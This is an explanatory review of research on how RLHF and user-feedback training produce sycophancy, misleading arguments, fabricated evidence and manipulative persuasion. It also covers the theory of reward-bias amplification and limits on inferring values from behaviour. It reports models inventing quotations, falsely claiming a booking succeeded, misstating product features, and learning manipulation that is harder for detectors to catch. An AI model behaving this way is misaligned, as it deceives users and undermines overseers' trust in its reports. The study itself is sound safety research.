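*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model then used those features to predict which response the evaluator chose, and it was right 71% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though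 not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

A second experiment used 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the bias because the researchers had picked each endorsing answer from 4,096 candidates as the one a related reward model scored highest, while a person had written the correction without any such selection. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement won 45% of the time. Human evaluators, who were not allowed to look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

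Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the audit on three datasets and also asked whether the agreement was warranted, which the earlier analysis had not done, since a user who is right should be told so. They scored how agreeable each response was and found that the more agreeable response won in a larger share of pairs than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

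The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims. This weakens the explanation that evaluators simply like being agreed with. For moral or interpersonal claims that the audit classed as invalid, agreement had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a 3-point advantage in Anthropic's data, and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

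Who judges the answers may explain part of that spread. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that feedback will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief will prefer the answer that shares it. Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both collect feedback this way, and Chatbot Arena had the largest bias on invalid moral claims. That result is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

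Sycophancy can also arise when evaluators make no mistakes. If most users in a dataset are right, evaluators will correctly prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. It will then overrate answers that agree with users who are wrong. Because this error is a departure from the evaluators' judgements, developers could reduce it by adding more comparisons in which the user is mistaken.

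What users want is less clear than the GPT-4o incident suggests. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each consulted a chatbot about ten decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or choosing investments. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Yet its advice brought people with opposite inclinations closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to drive them apart. People found a deliberately more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

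That result counts against the simple idea that AI companies compete by making their chatbots more flattering, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy among 102 other models. The result is weaker evidence about training on thumbs-up ratings, because their participants rated a chatbot after a decision it was supposed to help with. Users can give a thumbs-up to any pleasant reply, including one about a quarrel or a business idea that nobody will check.

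Language models used as evaluators can also come to favor agreement because of their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking criteria for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on criteria that promoted each of 20 such values, and another copy on criteria that promoted the opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group gave unwarranted agreement 0.3 points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 points, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 random ones gave differences in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that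 a slight bias in the reward produces a bias in the policy that grows with training.

### How a small lead becomes a large change

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this growth happens. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ, which gives each response a weight of e^(r/λ). Write s for 1/λ, the strength of optimisation, so that a larger s means more pressure. Let g be 1 when a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 when it doesn't. Their first theorem says:

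change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(s·r)) / average of e^(s·r)

Both terms on the right are computed over responses from the starting policy. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training increases agreement with the false belief exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights e^(s·r). The formula follows because the average of g under the new policy is the starting policy's average of g·e^(s·r) divided by its average of e^(s·r). Subtracting the starting policy's average of g leaves the covariance of g and e^(s·r) in the numerator.

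When optimisation is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends on a simpler quantity, the mean reward gap. This is the average reward of the agreeing responses minus the average reward of the correcting ones. If the gap is positive, a small amount of training increases agreement.

Shapira and colleagues connect the reward gap to the evaluators using mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting response. For each pair, they compute ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that evaluators pick the agreeing response. The average over all mixed pairs is the mixed-pair bias statistic. It equals the mean reward gap if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the evaluators correctly and the reward model has unlimited data.

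Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and evaluators prefer an answer that agrees with it 62% of the time, whichever agreeing and disagreeing answers they compare. The reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing is then ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. If the starting policy agrees 40% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.67 to 1. Training at strength 2 multiplies those odds by e^(2 × 0.49), about 2.66, which raises them to 1.77 to 1, so the policy agrees 64% of the time. At strength 10, the multiplier is about 134 and the policy agrees 99% of the time. The table also includes a starting policy that rarely agrees.

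| Optimisation strength s | Starts at 40% agreement | Starts at 1% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 64% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 89% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 57% |

The example holds even if no evaluator is gullible. Evaluators favour the agreeing answer by a modest majority, with 38 per cent of judgements going against it, and the reward model captures that preference accurately. Optimisation at strength 10 then produces a policy that almost always gives the agreeing answer.

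Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the starting policy is confident of its own answer, because there are few agreeing responses for training to favour. The right-hand column shows that this protection is limited. The policy that starts at 1% agreement hardly changes at strength 2, but at strength 10 it agrees more than half the time.

The preference for agreement in the audited datasets is slightly below 62%. With a preference of 59%, the same calculation raises the policy's rate of agreement from 40% to 96% at strength 10, and with 52% the rate rises to about 60%. The dataset preferences are averages over warranted and unwarranted agreement, so they can't be used to predict how often a model will agree with false beliefs. They do suggest that biases an audit would classify as weak can still matter once training optimises against them.

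Best-of-n sampling works similarly, except that only the order of the scores matters. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correction, the method returns an agreeing answer whenever it draws at least one. If the policy agrees 40% of the time, the method returns an agreeing answer 64% of the time with 2 draws and 99% of the time with 10, whether the lead is 0.49 points or 0.01.

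### Why a majority for agreement does not settle it

Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy does not always grow when most evaluators prefer agreement, because a majority does not guarantee a positive reward gap. The gap depends on average log-odds rather than the number of wins, and log-odds become extremely negative when a response almost never wins. A few cases in which the agreeing response almost always loses can therefore outweigh many in which it usually wins.

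Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are gentle and beat a correction 65% of the time. The tenth endorses something outrageous, such as stopping a child's medicine, and beats a correction only once in 500 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 58.5% of their comparisons with corrections. But a gentle answer scores 0.62 points above a correction and an outrageous one scores 6.2 points below it, so agreeing answers score 0.06 points below a correction on average. A very small amount of training on this reward would reduce agreement.

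Stronger training reverses that. At strength 2, the outrageous answers almost disappear, but the gentle ones become more common relative to the corrections, and a policy that started at 40% agreement ends at 67%. A negative reward gap therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because it predicts only the direction of the first small step, and real training takes many more.

The reversal can also go the other way. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1 and nearly every correction scores 0, but a rare correction scores far more. Suppose one correction in a hundred is an outstanding explanation that scores 3. A policy that starts at 40% agreement rises to 50% at strength 2, then falls to 14% at strength 3, because by then the rare explanation outweighs everything else. Developers who measure only average rewards would expect neither reversal. They would need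 to know about the best-scoring answers of each kind, which evaluators see least often.

The link from evaluators to reward also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. When people's choices don't fit it, the statistic can be positive while the gap is negative, as Shapira and colleagues show with an example of four responses. They also show that a bias of 0.49 still ensures a positive gap if all the choice probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 20% and 80% and the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by less than about 8 percentage points on average.

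### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, favour false beliefs. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then compared the two groups' average scores.

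On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. Corrective responses had the higher average on the rest, so the same training can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation by applying best-of-n sampling to a different model. Drawing more samples made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts tilted towards agreement and less sycophantic on prompts tilted towards correction. This is good support for the theory because the researchers had sorted the prompts using responses from other models. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' errors more often than the version it started from, although this compares only one pair of models.

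If training can raise or lower sycophancy depending on the prompt and on what the starting policy tends to write, we should expect earlier results to look contradictory. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to select answers, the selected answers were less likely to change to fit the user's stated view or to repeat the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repetition of users' mistakes increased, as did biased feedback on their work. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or imitation of example answers must have contributed.

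The 30% to 40% figure needs some caution. Instructions to support the user change an answer's style as well as its content, and a reward model may score an encouraging, unhedged tone higher regardless of content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models were also small by the standards of deployed systems.

Audits of public data are also limited because datasets seldom record much about the people who made the judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that evaluator identifiers are often missing, and that information about evaluators' workload, breaks or earlier tasks is usually unavailable. If tired or distressed evaluators reward agreement more, an audit of the responses would reveal the preference but not its cause.

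### A penalty on agreeing with false beliefs

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose leaves the evaluators' judgements alone and changes the reward. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, it subtracts a fixed penalty from every response that endorses the belief. The right penalty for a given prompt is:

penalty = (1/s) · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(s·r) over the starting policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. In the 62% example, the penalty is 0.49, equal to the undeserved lead, and the policy still agrees 40% of the time after training, whatever the training strength.

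Shapira and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. It keeps RLHF's relative probabilities within the set of agreeing answers and within the set of corrections, so whatever else the policy learns from the reward about clarity or detail is preserved. The researchers have not trained a model this way. Others have found that subtracting an agreement score reduces sycophancy in best-of-n selection, which suggests that the basic idea works.

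The guarantee is modest because it only stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. A policy that endorsed 40% of false beliefs before training still endorses 40% afterward. Working out a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much work, so the practical version uses a single penalty for all false beliefs. This keeps average agreement steady, but agreement rises on some prompts and falls on others.

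The penalty assumes that evaluators' only error is to overrate answers that endorse a false belief. Applying it therefore requires knowing which beliefs are false. For trivia questions, a developer can use an answer key, but no key exists for a user's account of a quarrel with a partner or a plan to leave a job, and GPT-4o did its damage in conversations much like these. Penalizing all agreement would remove the need for a key, but it would also penalize a model for telling people they are right when they are.

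The penalty also needs a detector that recognises agreement, such as a language model acting as judge or a probe that reads the policy's internal activity. An answer can endorse a belief without stating agreement, by leaving out the objection or by discussing how to carry out a plan without asking whether it is wise. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built for unwarranted agreement matched human verdicts on 92% of examples in one check and 93% in another, which is accurate enough to measure a fixed model but may not be accurate enough to train against.

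The earlier example of a policy that agrees 40% of the time shows why. Suppose the detector misses the tenth of its agreeing answers that agree by implication. The penalty cancels the lead of the agreeing answers the detector catches, but the missed ones keep their 0.49-point lead. At strength 2, total agreement rises only to 44%, and the correction seems to be working. At strength 10, it reaches 90%, and the detector misses nearly all of it. A developer who used the same detector to monitor training would see measured agreement fall from 36% to 6% by strength 10.

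Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any practical detector will make systematic errors, and that optimising against it risks exploiting them. Williams and colleagues had already found something similar in their simulation of user feedback, when they tried using language models as judges to filter out manipulative responses during training. The filter helped in some settings, but in others it backfired and the policies learned manipulation that was harder to spot.

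## An experiment on misleading evaluators and its failed replication

The best-known evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead their human evaluators comes from a single experiment, and a later review found serious faults in its code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks with right answers, then paid people to judge output from before and after training. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the output, but hardly any more of it was correct. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

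### Approval without correctness

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). The researchers cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had to choose one and argue for it. They trained it twice, with different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from general preferences in Chatbot Arena.

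The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with 34 tests each on average. A program had to pass all of them to count as correct. The researchers had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate one. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, compared with 0.63 between different people's judgements and 0.49 between actual correctness and people's judgements.

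For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of a passage at 250 words a minute. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators in both groups did not know which version of a model they were judging, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

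| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in wrongly accepted answers as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points, from the first and third rows of the table. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers than before. In the first row, their final error rate was above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

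The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 for each row. If each answer received one judgement, chance would typically move such a difference by about 7 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the results. Less effort from the evaluators probably doesn't either, because they spent at least as long on the trained models' output. When Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness, the policies became more accurate and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

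Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before RLHF, the inventions were sometimes nonsense, and the model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were coherent. One supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programming model's code was harder to read after RLHF, which led people to rely more on their own tests. One evaluator was certain that a wrong program was correct. It passed all four tests the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's.

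### The passages that went missing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task with the original code and the Chatbot Arena reward model, and the reward again rose during training while accuracy slipped. But the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions, so they looked more closely at the code.

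The reviewers found that the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument without the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage. The reviewers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. A policy that answered the remaining 12% or so correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

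The programming task had similar limits. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and allowed only 384 tokens for a solution, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. The reviewers did not expect this to account for most of the programming result. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and people check programs with easy tests. The result is therefore a believable case of a policy learning what its evaluators miss. However, the case is fairly artificial because the reward was a hand-written rule, and with only ten evaluators the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

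Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading task. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

### What the repair leaves open

To test the effect of the missing text, the reviewers removed the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the policy clearly needed the full passages to learn the right answers. But the reward hacking did not return, which contradicts the review's summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for it. The newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to prevent the hacking. The reviewers did not test those two changes separately; each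 run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they were working on an academic budget.

The prompts are a strong candidate. They describe a checker that compares the policy's quotations with the passage and marks each as verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Inventing quotations was one of the main tricks that had fooled people. If the checker was running in both repaired versions, it would have kept that trick from increasing the reward even when the reward model had no access to the passage.

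The reviewers counted reward hacking only when the reward rose and accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues had instead claimed that approval rose while correctness barely changed. A policy whose accuracy stayed near chance while its arguments grew more convincing would fit that claim but not the reviewers' definition. Deciding whether this happened would require human evaluators, and the review had none. The reviewers also did not fix the task-specific reward model or the programming task.

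The original team replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators cannot check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model without the article imitates real supervision. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so.

The first point has some merit, since people can read only a little of a passage in three minutes. But the evaluators had the passage and could look for the relevant part. And weak supervision is a reason to limit what the reward model sees, but not to hide most of the passage from the policy. The paper described its training as a standard pipeline and mentioned neither restriction, so readers could not have known that the policy had almost no chance of learning the task.

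An example with invented numbers shows what such a restriction does. Suppose evaluators accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a more polished argument adds 20 points to both. Without the added polish, they accept 55% of the answers from a policy that is right half the time. If the policy can learn to be right 90% of the time, acceptance rises to 67%, and polish raises it further to 87%. If it cannot learn the right answers, polish is the only way to raise acceptance, which reaches 75% even though the policy is still right only half the time.

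Evaluators now accept 60% of wrong answers in both cases, but the second policy gives more wrong answers, so the ones people accept make up 30% of its output, compared with 6% of the first policy's. The repaired run's 72% accuracy is therefore encouraging about the number of errors, but it is no evidence about how convincing the remaining 28% of answers are.

### Hired evaluators and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has led to misleading behavior in deployed systems such as GPT-4o. They question how strong the effect is in ordinary pipelines that use hired evaluators, because the known failures in deployed products came from training on users' reactions.

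Hired evaluators and users have different weaknesses as sources of feedback. Hired evaluators follow written guidelines and usually have no personal stake in the answer, and their employer can give them more time, better tools or a bonus for accuracy. Users react when they feel like it, often with one click, to answers about their own lives. They know what they wanted and may later find out whether the advice worked, but usually only after they have clicked. Williams and colleagues note that companies are drawn to user feedback because it is free, fits their commercial interest in satisfied customers and allows more personalisation.

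In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one of the policies for the reading task learned from Chatbot Arena votes, which are close to user feedback, but hired evaluators then judged its answers.

Users and hired evaluators share some weaknesses. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The policy learned to report a successful booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. A hired evaluator who read only the conversation would have been fooled in the same way. Theories of partly informed evaluators address this problem directly.

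*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict when users of its chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. Meta then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had learned from expert evaluators. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Its helpfulness score fell, its tone became bubblier, and over-optimised versions learned to end replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The heart model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely like being refused.

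About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. Even such a rare reaction changed the chatbot's overall tone. This is evidence from real people that a policy learned to please them, but the test did not measure whether they came to believe anything false.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied that question with simulated users. Its chatbots advised on shopping, restaurants and courses, and could always see the true facts about every option, so the objection about missing passages does not apply. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation still taught them to mislead, because they had an incentive to do so when the truth was disappointing. Users' satisfaction rose while the value of their choices fell below zero, the score for buying nothing. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions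 had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when none did.

Their remedy is to show evaluators a simulated outcome of the user's decision before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and value then rose together, and they report that the method also helped real participants in an online study. The method relies on the simulated outcomes being reasonably accurate and, above all, not being influenced by the chatbot's own claims.

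### Later tests of learned persuasion

In the largest study with human subjects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) explicitly trained for persuasion. They had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with language models. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With Llama models, this moved opinions a further 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. With the leading commercial models, it moved opinions a further 0.63 points on average.

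A reward model fitted to how real people changed their minds can make a language model more persuasive to new people, and also somewhat less accurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to use fabricated information made more of them but was no more persuasive. Making more factual claims did increase persuasion, and it tended to reduce accuracy. The method only selected among replies and did not retrain the policy, so it probably applied less optimisation pressure than RLHF would.

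Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did retrain the policy, although its audience was another language model. Small Qwen models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and were rewarded for raising a juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. They were given a full list of the evidence and told to use only that. With a sceptical juror, their fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. They also fabricated more in simulated house sales and nutrition advice, which were not part of the training.

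Not all of this was deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true, the models accepted some of them, and they got worse at spotting these fabrications as training went on. Teaching them to detect fabrication did not reliably make them more honest. Combining a penalty for misleading tactics with guidance on acceptable ones and a few clean examples worked better. Like the penalty on agreeing with false beliefs, this penalty requires a detector that recognises the tactic, which is easier when every claim can be compared with a fixed list of evidence.

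Both persuasion studies rewarded a change of belief whether or not the new belief was true, whereas evaluators in RLHF are at least trying to reward good answers. Measuring the effect in an ordinary pipeline would take a policy with full information, a reward model fitted to judgements of correctness, and people to judge the errors that remain. The judging would be feasible, at 78 hours, about half of what Wen and colleagues used. This assumes three minutes per answer and a sample of about 390 wrong answers from before training and 390 from after, mixed with equal numbers of right ones. A sample of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that people accept.

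## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The experiments on misleading answers used tasks with an answer key, so researchers could count the evaluators' mistakes, but most of what people want from an AI system has no answer key. One alternative is to infer what people want from what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An IRL system observes someone's choices and looks for a reward function (a score for every action in every situation) that would explain those choices. An evaluator's picks between pairs of answers are also choices, so RLHF has the same difficulties as IRL.

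### The easy goal inference problem

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Christiano simplified the task as far as he could and called the result the "easy goal inference problem". An AI with unlimited computing power is given a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to produce a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. There is nothing left to find out about the person's behaviour, yet Christiano considered the problem wide open. He thought it would be very tough even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

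An AI that has only the family doctor's table can only imitate the doctor, so it will prescribe the wrong drugs whenever the doctor would have. To do better, it has to know which prescriptions were mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of the doctor would reproduce every mistake, so the usual machine learning standard, that a more accurate model is a better one, doesn't help here. The AI can improve on the doctor only through its account of the errors, which is why Christiano called that account "the main affair".

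The error models in use are simple and mostly add random noise to otherwise good choices. Christiano objected that people are not rational agents with noise added. Evolution shaped how they make decisions, so a principled answer to what the brain is optimising would probably be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants the AI to pursue. He doubted that human imperfections would be any easier to describe than human behaviour as a whole.

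### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They extended it in a conference paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the reward R scores the available actions and the planner p turns that reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and lapses. The AI sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), so any pair that produces π fits the evidence perfectly.

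Take someone who sets an alarm for six every evening, then switches it off every morning and goes back to sleep. At least five pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | How an AI would serve that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest-scoring action | 1 for setting the alarm, 1 for switching it off, 0 for anything else | Leave things as they are |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest-scoring action | −1 for setting the alarm, −1 for switching it off, 0 for anything else | Prevent both |
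| Indifferent: sets the alarm and switches it off whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Do anything at all |
| Plans well in the evening, gives in to sleepiness in the morning | High for getting up at six | Get the person out of bed |
| Same as the row above, but reverses the reward before planning | Low for getting up at six | Keep the person in bed |

Most people would choose the fourth row, but more observation would not give them further reason to, because all five pairs predict the same behaviour every evening and morning. In the last row, the reversed values and reversed planning cancel out, so a person who wants to sleep in and always plans against that wish behaves exactly like one who wants to get up and sometimes fails.

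The basic theorem is that for every behaviour π and every reward R, some planner turns R into π. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward. For example, if a person has two situations with two options each, there are four possible behaviours. With any three candidate rewards, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners, because a planner assigns one of the four behaviours to each reward. For each reward, exactly 16 of the 64 produce the behaviour that the AI observed. If all the planners start out equally likely, that behaviour has a probability of one quarter under every reward, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it leaves the AI's beliefs about the reward unchanged.

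Guessing the reward can lead to large losses. Suppose that under some reward the best plan scores 10 and the worst scores −10. A plan that scores v under this reward scores −v under the reversed one, where the best possible score is also 10. Compared with the best plan, the AI therefore loses 10 − v in one case and 10 + v in the other. The larger of these is at least 10, so no plan can guarantee a loss below half of the largest possible loss, which is 20.

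IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. Several rewards may also explain a perfectly rational person's behaviour, but observing that person in more environments can show which is correct. More environments need not help if the person is irrational, because the same unknown planner may be producing their behaviour in all of them.

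### Why simplicity does not settle it

Theorems of this type usually matter little once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must produce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The programs for the first three rows of the table are barely longer than that, because they add only a line or two, such as "score 1 if this is what the person would do".

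A believable pair of values and mistakes seems to need much more detail, because it must include how strong every bias is and how that strength varies. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Two parts of this argument are proved, given a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as picking a maximum or adding a minus sign, are short:

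- The three degenerate pairs are within a fixed number of bits of the shortest pair that fits.
- Reversing both the planner and the reward changes the length by no more than that number.

The claim that a believable pair is much longer is still a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that biases take a lot of detail to describe, that people disagree between and within cultures about what counts as rational, and that a long search has found no simple recipe for separating values from biases. The results also depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the believable pair has the shortest program.

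The conjecture could be false. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might compute that person's real reward along the way. Even then, the believable pair would only be about as short as the degenerate pairs, because they could run the same program and ignore the intermediate steps.

"A fixed number of bits" can also be a large difference. A simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so ten bits amount to odds of about 1,000 to 1. If the believable pair were always ten bits shorter than its reversal, simplicity would be enough to identify the right one. But the theorem doesn't determine which of the two is shorter, and a program that seeks rewards looks much like one that avoids penalties. The reversed reward is therefore a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

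### What has to come from outside the data

People can judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which let a learner prefer one pair of planner and reward function over another when both pairs produce the same behaviour.

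Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a contestant in a spelling competition who gets a letter wrong, swears, says "I'm such an idiot" and blushes. If the AI treats shame as evidence of having failed at something one wanted, it can infer that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. Similarly, a groan on waking at nine supports the fourth row of the table. With such an assumption, simplicity becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that shame means much the same thing each time. But designers have to supply the assumption, and behaviour cannot confirm it. A crude version is also dangerous, because an AI that simply tried to minimise shame might keep people out of spelling competitions.

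Another reply is to use evidence other than ordinary choices. Steinhardt and Evans, also on the AI Alignment Forum, discuss the idea that people choose more in line with their values after they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options. To show why such evidence might be needed, they give the example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations, but it may still be wrong. People who doubt it rely on what they know about addiction.

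Reflection and regret are useful evidence, but the theorem still applies to them. Christiano's complete table already contains what Bob would say after a month of thought, and a planner that outputs his behaviour reproduces that entry too. To give the entry more weight than his daily smoking, the AI must assume that reflection reveals values better than habit does. That is a normative assumption, though probably one that most people would accept.

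Researchers sometimes already know the reward, which helps them infer people's mistakes from behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work that estimated people's skill at a driving task using the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad. Economists face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone does not determine someone's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once. But if a player serving in a game wants to win it, researchers can infer the player's beliefs under reasonable restrictions on what those beliefs could be. Applying such findings to a task where nobody knows the reward requires assuming that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both tasks. Attempts to learn biases from data often depend on this assumption.

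Christiano's more modest reply is that a simple error model is good enough in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. He thought it probably could not work for designing a city or running a company. Those are the tasks where an AI that only imitated people would waste the most potential.

Researchers can also restrict the list of planners. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred both the preferences and the biases of simulated agents choosing between vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the study allowed only six planners, none of them anti-rational, so its success is no surprise. Even then, Evans and colleagues could sometimes conclude only that either the agent's choices were very noisy or the agent did not foresee its own temptations.

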